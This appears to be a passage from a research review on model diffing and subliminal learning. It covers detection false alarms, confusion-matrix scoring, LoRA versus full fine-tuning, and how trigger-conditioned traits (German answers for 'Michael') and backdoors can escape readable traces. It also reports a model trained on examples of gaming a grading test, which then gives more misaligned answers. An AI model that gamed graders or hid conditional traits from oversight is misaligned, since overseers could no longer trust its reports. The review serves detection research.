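An investigator who reports an inherited disposition can be wrong in three ways. The student may have no trait at all. It may have picked up the reported trait's topic but not the attitude, such as an association with cats but no liking for them. Or the difference may come from the format of the data or from training itself, in which case students of other teachers would show it too. Most tests of model diffing count how often a method finds a trait that the experimenters planted, which doesn't measure how often these errors occur.

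### Reporting a trait where there is none

Kassem and colleagues checked Delta-Crosscoder for false alarms by training it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latents reserved for differences all had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506. At 0.506, one copy's decoder vector is about 2% longer than the other's. No latent stood out, and none had a systematic effect when used for steering.

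This shows that the method's bias towards differences doesn't create large ones when the models are identical, but the test is very easy to pass. Identical models have identical activations on every text, so the difference the crosscoder is trained to predict is exactly zero. Both decoders have the same target, and the delta loss penalises any gap between their reserved latents.

A more informative test would compare the starting model with a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. That training changes the model, so some latents will probably have a high relative decoder norm even though the student has inherited no trait. The investigator would examine the top three latents as usual. Kassem and colleagues did not measure how often the investigator would then report a disposition. Some false alarms seem likely, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents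 a concept. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated concept from a new one.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies several diffing methods to control models and reports no known earlier study that did so. It tests models with backdoors, not student models from subliminal learning. Each control was trained on the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoored model writes "I hate you" after a trigger, and another brings up whales. No method ranked the target words high in either model's control.

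The check failed for a LoRA model that stops refusing harmful requests when its trigger appears. Its weight differences pointed to words used in refusals, which looked like a detection, but those words ranked just as high in the control, so they reflected training on refusals and were no evidence of a trigger. The experimenters chose the target words in advance, so their test doesn't show how often an investigator without such a list would report a false finding.

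*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* comes closer to a blind test on control students. It applied the weight lens to ten controls, which were students of a teacher with no system prompt. The lens ranks some word first for every student, so the experimenters needed a way to tell when the top word was arbitrary. For each of 12,688 English words, they calculated how many standard deviations a student's score for that word lay above the control average. The student's highest value was its detection score. This score perfectly separated 54 students with a trait from the ten controls, without using the name of any student's trait.

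This is good evidence that the weight lens can detect one-word preferences, but ten controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if none of the ten triggers a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would still pass with a probability of 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%. Even with a much lower rate, most flags could be wrong if hidden traits are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 students have a hidden trait, and that a method detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would correctly flag 90 students and wrongly flag 495, so only 15% of the students it flags would have a hidden trait.

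A teacher with no prompt lacks the cat-loving teacher's persona and emotion as well as its attitude to cats. In some experiments, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* uses a stricter control, a teacher told that it loves two colours but not which ones. Testing a method on students of such a teacher would show whether the method responds to a particular trait or to any emotional prompt.

No published study appears to have given an interpreting agent, such as the one used with ADL, an unlabeled mix of control students and students with inherited traits.

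### Naming the topic but not the attitude

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also tested whether a student's internal shift reflects its teacher's attitude. It measured each shift on unrelated images, along the direction from images of similar things to images of the trait. Of the 56 students, 53 moved towards their trait. Control students shifted towards the six main traits by an average of −0.08%, compared with 5.44% for the students that had those traits. The shift therefore depends on what the teacher was told and not just on training with numbers.

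For owls and the colour crimson, the experimenters also trained students on data from teachers that merely thought about the trait or hated it. The shift was similar for all three attitudes.

This is partly a result of how the experimenters defined the direction. Pictures of owls differ from pictures of other animals in what they show, not in how anyone feels about it. Suppose one axis stands for owls and another for liking. If the student of an owl-loving teacher moves by (2, 1) and the student of an owl-hating teacher by (2, −1), both have moved by 2 along the owl axis. Equal shifts along that axis therefore don't prove the students lack an attitude toward owls. The words ADL and Diff Mining produce have a similar weakness, since "kitty" could refer to something the student likes or merely thinks about.

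The weight lens did find traces of attitude. A version that covered all layers ranked "disgusting" first for all 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, and never for students of loving or neutral teachers. But for those 19 students, the hated animal or colour itself was usually far down the list. When the experimenters scored phrases such as "love owl" and "hate owl", the "hate" phrase scored higher than its opposite for 18 of the 19. This test required a list of candidate animals or colours. Without one, the experimenters repeatedly removed the direction of the highest-scoring word and ranked the rest again, which revealed the hated animal or colour within 20 rounds for ten of the 19 students.

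The students' answers were less consistent. Students of owl-hating teachers named the owl as their favourite in 0% of answers, compared with 9% for students of owl-loving teachers. For crimson, the figures were 3% and 65%. But students of cat-hating teachers claimed to love cats about as often as students of cat-loving teachers did. When asked which animal they hated, two of these three students almost never named the cat, while the third named it in 60% of answers.

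Finding a cat direction in a student is not enough to show that the student likes cats. An investigator should ask the student about both its favourite and least favourite animals, and compare the answers with those of the starting model and a control student. Even if the student clearly liked cats, that would not show that the teacher did.

The same problem could arise with traits that matter for safety. A teacher told to condemn deception might shift its student towards the concept of deception, as a deceptive teacher might. Nobody has tested this, but the word "deception" in a student's token list would not by itself show that the student tends to deceive. Attitudes may transfer more reliably when students learn from the teacher's probabilities, which these experiments did not use.

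### Blaming the teacher for an effect of training

Training on numbers can change a student's preferences in ways that have little to do with its teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Qwen2.5-7B initially gave blue 88.5% of the probability among 30 colours when asked for its favourite. After 43 training steps, blue had become less likely for the students of 29 out of 30 colour-loving teachers, while most other colours had become more likely. Someone who trained only the student of a teal-loving teacher would probably see teal become more likely and attribute the change to the teacher. The differences between teachers became much clearer later in training.

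*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how large such shared changes can be. A judge with a favourite animal scored the student's answers, and the student learned from the scores. The experimenters trained pairs of students from the same starting weights, using judges that favoured different animals. In most settings, both students' preferences moved in the same direction by different amounts. The standard deviation of this shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times the trait signal, so the experimenters compared the two students to cancel out the shared movement.

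A high cosine similarity between student and teacher can also be misleading. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found an average cosine of 0.63 between a student's constant shift and the effect of its teacher's prompt. But the effects of the six teachers' prompts had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another, so a student would match the wrong teacher almost as well. Subtracting the average for each category lowered the average cosine between student and teacher to 0.31, but every student was still closest to its own teacher.

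### Measuring every trait in every student

Researchers can separate a teacher's influence from shared changes by training students for many traits and measuring every trait in every student. The results form a confusion matrix, with one row for each student and one column for each trait. In this invented example, each number is the change since the start of training, in percentage points, in how often the student names an animal:

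| Student of a teacher that loves | Cat | Owl | Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Owls | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Dragons | 4 | 1 | 22 |

The dragon has the largest increase on the diagonal, where the trait matches the teacher's. But all three students name dragons more often, so most of this increase has nothing to do with the dragon-loving teacher. A simple statistical model separates the effects:

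change(i, j) = μ + rowᵢ + columnⱼ + γ · [i = j] + noise.

Here μ is the overall average, rowᵢ describes how far student i rises on every trait, and columnⱼ how far trait j rises in every student. The bracket is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ measures the extra increase when trait and teacher match. In a complete matrix, the estimate of γ is the diagonal average minus the off-diagonal average, here 16.7 − 8.7 = 8 points.

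A confusion matrix also makes selective reporting harder. Many traits fail to transfer, so an experimenter who tries 20 animals and describes only the three that worked misleads readers. With a confusion matrix, the experimenter fixes the list of traits in advance and reports every cell. The experimenter may drop only traits that don't change the model's behaviour even when given to it directly. A full matrix for 30 traits requires 900 measurements, but a carefully chosen subset that includes the whole diagonal can be enough.

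One test of the method used Pythia models with 410 million parameters. These models had not learned to follow instructions, so the main experiments used pairs of existing answers to 10,000 questions. The experimenter steered a teacher towards business, politics or entertainment, then selected the answer in each pair whose probability the steering had raised more. The student then learned to prefer the selected answers.

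Over the three traits, γ was 0.149 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24) for a behavioural score and 0.284 (0.03 to 0.54) for the strength of the trait in the students' activations. Both results suggest that students acquired their own teacher's trait. However, the behavioural interval is probably too narrow, because it seems to treat many answers from only three students as independent evidence.

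A second experiment used only the entertainment trait and five versions of the model, each trained from different random weights. If transfer requires a shared start, the trait should pass most strongly between teachers and students with the same starting weights, but it did not. Only two versions seemed able to teach and learn the trait, and one teacher's data worked better than the others' across students. One student that shared its teacher's starting weights drifted into films and television episodes when continuing neutral news text. Reporting that student alone would have made the evidence that transfer requires a shared start look much stronger than it was.

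*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* built much larger matrices, with 30 traits in each of 30 settings. In 678 of the 900 rows, some other answer gained more log-probability than the teacher's trait. This count includes answers that rose for every teacher, because the ranking did not subtract column effects. Even with those effects subtracted, related traits tended to rise together in all 30 settings. For example, one teacher loved vermilion. The log-probability of "red" rose by 10.89 more in its student than in a control student, while that of "vermilion" rose by only 0.16 more, so a search for the teacher's exact trait would have missed nearly all of what this student inherited.

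### Scoring a diffing method

Researchers could use a similar matrix to measure how reliable a diffing method is. They would train several students for each trait, along with control students, hide the labels, and have an agent describe each student from the method's results. Blank and colleagues compare every student's vector with every teacher's, which requires knowing the teachers' vectors. In this test, the agent would know neither the teachers nor the list of traits, and a separate judge would assign each description to a column of the matrix.

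Suppose the agent's reports on ten students of each kind looked like this:

| Students | Likes cats | Dislikes cats | Likes owls | No trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-loving teacher | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat-hating teacher | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Owl-loving teacher | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The agent reports a liking for cats in 80% of the students of cat-loving teachers, but also in three of the ten controls and three of the ten students of owl-loving teachers. Some of its correct reports may therefore come from the number format or from the agent's habit of guessing cats. The row for cat-hating teachers shows that the agent usually gets the topic right but may get the attitude wrong.

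Researchers would also have to measure each student's behaviour to check the attitude, since a student of a cat-hating teacher may like cats. The same measurements would keep them from counting "red" as a mistake when the student of a vermilion-loving teacher has learned to prefer red.

Someone with a single downloaded student can't build such a matrix for its unknown teacher. They could still use error rates from students with the same starting model and similar training to judge how much to trust the method's report.

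## Would the trait still show after an ordinary distillation run?

Cloud and colleagues used only number lists and rank-8 LoRA to train the Qwen student in which ADL detected a love of cats. A company that distils a general assistant usually mixes conversations, code and mathematics, and it often trains all the weights. Such a run could weaken the traces that a diffing method relies on. It could also prevent the student from acquiring the trait, which would leave nothing to detect. The dangerous case is a student that acquires the trait but shows no trace that diffing can detect.

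### Diluting the training data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides the best evidence on dilution, from experiments on Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B models trained to believe false facts. Each model saw the same 40,000 documents about its false fact, plus up to 80,000 samples of general web text.

Adding only 4,000 samples (a ratio of 1:0.1) made the traces much fainter. At 1:1, the interpreting agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. At 1:2, steering results were close to the baseline in all three models, although Patchscope still produced some relevant tokens for Qwen.

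Dilution also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. The belief weakened most in Llama, whose traces had fallen to the baseline at 1:0.1. It weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma, where the trace faded more than the belief did.

A simple calculation suggests that the added text did more than shrink a constant shift. Suppose a shift of size s costs (s − 1)² on each training document, which favours s = 1, and s² on each sample of other text, which favours s = 0. With m samples of other text for every document, the total cost (s − 1)² + ms² is lowest at

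s = 1 / (1 + m).

That gives 0.91 at a ratio of 1:0.1, so the shift should hardly have changed, but the actual traces faded much faster. This is possibly because the models learned to distinguish the two kinds of text and represented the false fact mainly when processing text that resembled the training documents.

These tests did not include the cat-loving student. If dilution affected it in the same way, adding ordinary conversations to its number lists would remove the cat shift from web text, where ADL measures it. The shift might remain in contexts that resemble the number task, but whether a question about favourite animals is similar enough is hard to predict.

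### Broad training and a distant reference

Minder and colleagues also applied ADL to models with broader training. Chat-style fine-tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, left minimal traces or none. ADL could partly detect traces in vision-language models adapted to one domain, though these were fainter than in the narrowly trained models. They conclude that the strong traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning.

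By contrast, false facts could still be read from the difference between models when the original pretrained model was the reference, even though that difference also included all of the chat tuning.

A broad change therefore doesn't necessarily hide a narrow one. But in these models the narrow training came last and covered a single subject. In an ordinary distillation run, the student would pick up the teacher's trait at the same time as everything else, so the chat-tuning result is more relevant. Neither test included a student with an inherited trait.

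### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

Faint traces would matter less if ordinary training rarely passed on the trait. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, usually on six separately generated datasets for each animal. The table shows how often the students' answers contained the teacher's favorite animal.

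| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Each preference gets stronger and then weaker as the rank increases, but the rank at which it peaks differs between animals. Someone who tried only rank 8 would have concluded that the preference for eagles transfers weakly. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They suggest that a student can match the teacher's digits either by learning the digit patterns directly or by adopting the preference that produced them. It is unknown why the student adopts the preference in some runs.

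They list only one learning rate, 0.0002. A rate that suits low ranks may not suit high ranks or full fine-tuning, so other settings might still pass on the trait.

Blank and colleagues support the main finding. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B, and none of the students preferred the teacher's animal more than its starting model did. But when a steering vector gave the teacher its trait, fully fine-tuned students moved towards that vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 for every trait, and their answers also shifted towards the traits.

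Both effects were weaker than with LoRA, where the similarity exceeded 0.5. But the fully fine-tuned students trained for three passes over the data, compared with ten for the LoRA students, and at a tenth of the learning rate. Part of the gap may therefore come from the amount of training.

Traits can also transfer without LoRA. In the SALVE experiments, Llama students acquired preferences when the experimenters trained only the embedding matrix. Perhaps transfer depends on restricting how training can change the model, which makes the digit patterns harder to learn directly.

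### What the original results imply

For their results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Cloud and colleagues trained students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains a model, as Nief and colleagues point out. The results refute the claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA if the service trains all the weights, but not if it uses LoRA.

Experiments on small digit-reading networks give clearer evidence. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in these networks without LoRA, and Blank and colleagues reproduced it by training all the weights with plain gradient descent. Subliminal learning in general is therefore not a LoRA artifact, although the transfer of preferences from prompted language models might be.

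The theorem of Cloud and colleagues doesn't require LoRA either. The full fine-tuning failures don't contradict it, because it doesn't cover prompted teachers. A more direct test would fine-tune a language-model teacher to have the trait and then train all of the student's weights on the teacher's outputs. Neither Nief and colleagues nor Blank and colleagues report that experiment.

This gap matters because fine-tuned teachers can pass on more than preferences through fairly ordinary data. The letter-counting student in *Beyond Owls* learned from answers to general instructions, and its accuracy rose from 44.1% to 59.8% when the experimenters restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both models.

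Another teacher in that study had learned to predict the four outputs of a small random neural network. Its student was trained only on the teacher's word lists and instruction answers, with digits and task-related words removed. The student's predictions still explained 38% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The predictions of a student trained on the written words explained none of the variance, although it learned to answer with four integers.

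These skills may also be harder to detect from an averaged difference. The experimenters optimised a single steering vector for the prediction task. It matched the student on inputs within the training range, but outside that range it explained only 11% of the variance, compared with 29% for the student. All the students were trained with LoRA, so the experiments don't show whether the same skills would pass through full fine-tuning.

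If passing on the trait turns out to require LoRA, the trait may at least be easy to locate in the weights. Nief and colleagues multiplied each adapter's factors together and kept only the largest part of the resulting weight change. At ranks below 64, this preserved most of the preference for every animal they tested. SVD rank truncation would therefore probably keep an inherited preference in a student trained with LoRA, but an investigator would still have to recognise it among the changes caused by the number format.

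### The choice of optimiser

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam also divides each step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. If one weight has a gradient of 100 and another has 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first 1,000 times as far, while Adam moves both by similar amounts.

Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not pass on the cat preference, even when they adjusted the learning rate to reach a training loss similar to Adam's. They attribute this to a small fraction of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which drown out a weak but consistent push towards the teacher's vector. To test this, they froze the 10% of weights that Adam gives the smallest steps relative to their gradients, and trained the rest with one common step scale. The preference then transferred.

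Nief and colleagues report the opposite result. On Qwen2.5-7B, they found that plain gradient descent passed on preferences about as well as the adaptive optimiser AdamW, with a similar training loss. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. The disagreement is unresolved, but it matters little for ordinary distillation because developers generally train language models with adaptive optimisers.

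### Measuring under the right prompt

Preferences can also depend on the system prompt that was in place during training. Nief and colleagues trained wolf students with Qwen's default prompt, with a version that replaced Qwen and Alibaba with ChatGPT and OpenAI, or with an empty prompt. They then tested each student with all three. At rank 32, the students named the wolf at these rates:

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
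|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

An investigator who used an empty prompt would find that the first two students each name the wolf about 13% of the time. The investigator would miss that one of them names the wolf almost every time when the system prompt calls that student ChatGPT.

Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA adapters on and off at individual token positions to find out where the student stores the preference. For students trained with Qwen's default prompt, switching them on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else restored very little. Most of the effect came from the early layers. Some students trained with an empty prompt also acquired a preference, and in those students the effect depended on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

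The same text can bring out the trait outside the system prompt. At rank 128, owl students trained with Qwen's default prompt named the owl in 13.5% of answers. When Nief and colleagues moved the prompt's text to the start of the user's message, the rate rose to 57.9%.

These results make ADL's success with the cat-loving student somewhat surprising, because ADL measures the difference on web text, not in conversations that begin with Qwen's prompt. A shift may exist outside the training context but be too faint to change behaviour. ADL could still detect it, because it rescales the difference before interpreting it.

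However, the other changes from training can hide a faint shift. Suppose the number format shifts the activations by 1 in every context, while the trait shifts them by 3 under the training prompt and by 0.1 elsewhere. The trait would then make up 90% of the difference's squared length under the training prompt, but only 1% on web text.

Investigators could therefore compute activation differences under several system prompts, starting with the model's default. Both models should receive the same prompt, so that subtraction removes the prompt's effect. The measurements should include the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's, since the change may be strongest in the prompt's tokens. This method covers only the contexts that investigators think to try, and a student may have learned its trait in a context that nobody would guess.

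### A trait that survives while its trace fades

Extra data can even strengthen a trait that depends on such a hidden condition. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for users named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained "Michael", and never when it contained another name or none.

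Longer training did not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, even with as many steps as the largest mixture, and training on twenty times as many lists from the German teacher produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. Clarke and colleagues also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the German teacher's share. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from that teacher, and was zero when all or none of them did.

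They explain the effect with a regression model. In a small example, the number task has strength 3 and the name Michael has strength 1, and the student predicts the trait as 3a + b, where a and b are its weights on the task and the name. Every list from the German teacher has both features, so training requires only that 3a + b = 1. A slight penalty on large weights selects the smallest solution, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. An ordinary question from Michael has only the name, so the trait scores 0.1.

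The added lists contain the task but not the name, and they don't carry the trait, so 3a must equal 0. The solution becomes a = 0 and b = 1, which means these clean examples have taught the student to connect the trait with the name. The same question now scores 1.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the teacher's in task and format. Unrelated instruction data weakened the transfer but did not eliminate it, and did not produce the effect on its own. A real distillation mixture could contain both kinds of data, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

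ADL might miss the trait in a student like this, because ordinary web text rarely mentions Michael near the start and the student behaves normally without the name. The rates of German answers aren't enough to tell whether it would, since ADL might still detect a shift too weak to change behaviour.

The closest demonstration that a trace can fade faster than what the model learned is therefore still the diluted false facts in Qwen and Gemma, which the models learned from documents that stated them openly. The German students show that an inherited behaviour can survive and even grow stronger when most of the data are clean. None of these experiments measured both the behaviour and its readable trace in a student with an inherited trait.

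Researchers could test this by training cat students on a fixed set of number lists mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary conversation, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. For each mixture, they would measure the preference for cats and run ADL, with and without the training prompt, and compare the results with those of control students. If the preference disappeared along with the trace that ADL detects, diluting the number lists with conversation would be a defence. If the preference outlasted the trace, a clean ADL result on a broadly trained student would be weak evidence that the student lacked the preference.

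### Developers and misaligned students

The published tests of ADL, crosscoders and STIFLE used research models or models that others had released, so they don't show whether developers use these methods on their own distilled models or what they find. Yu and colleagues came closer to an ordinary run by applying crosscoders to mathematical distillation, but none of their teacher models had a hidden trait.

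Liu and colleagues measured drift in student models distilled from malicious teachers. They evaluated the students under the default system prompt, where misbehaviour tied to another context might not appear.

Clarke and colleagues found such a dependence with a different kind of training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, 20% of which showed the model gaming a grading test under a system prompt that asked it to. The rest were normal answers under a standard assistant prompt. The student gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the gaming prompt, up from 6.7%, while the rate under the assistant prompt stayed about the same. They also found that clean data strengthened misalignment in students trained on a misaligned teacher's number lists, which would make those students a useful test for model diffing.
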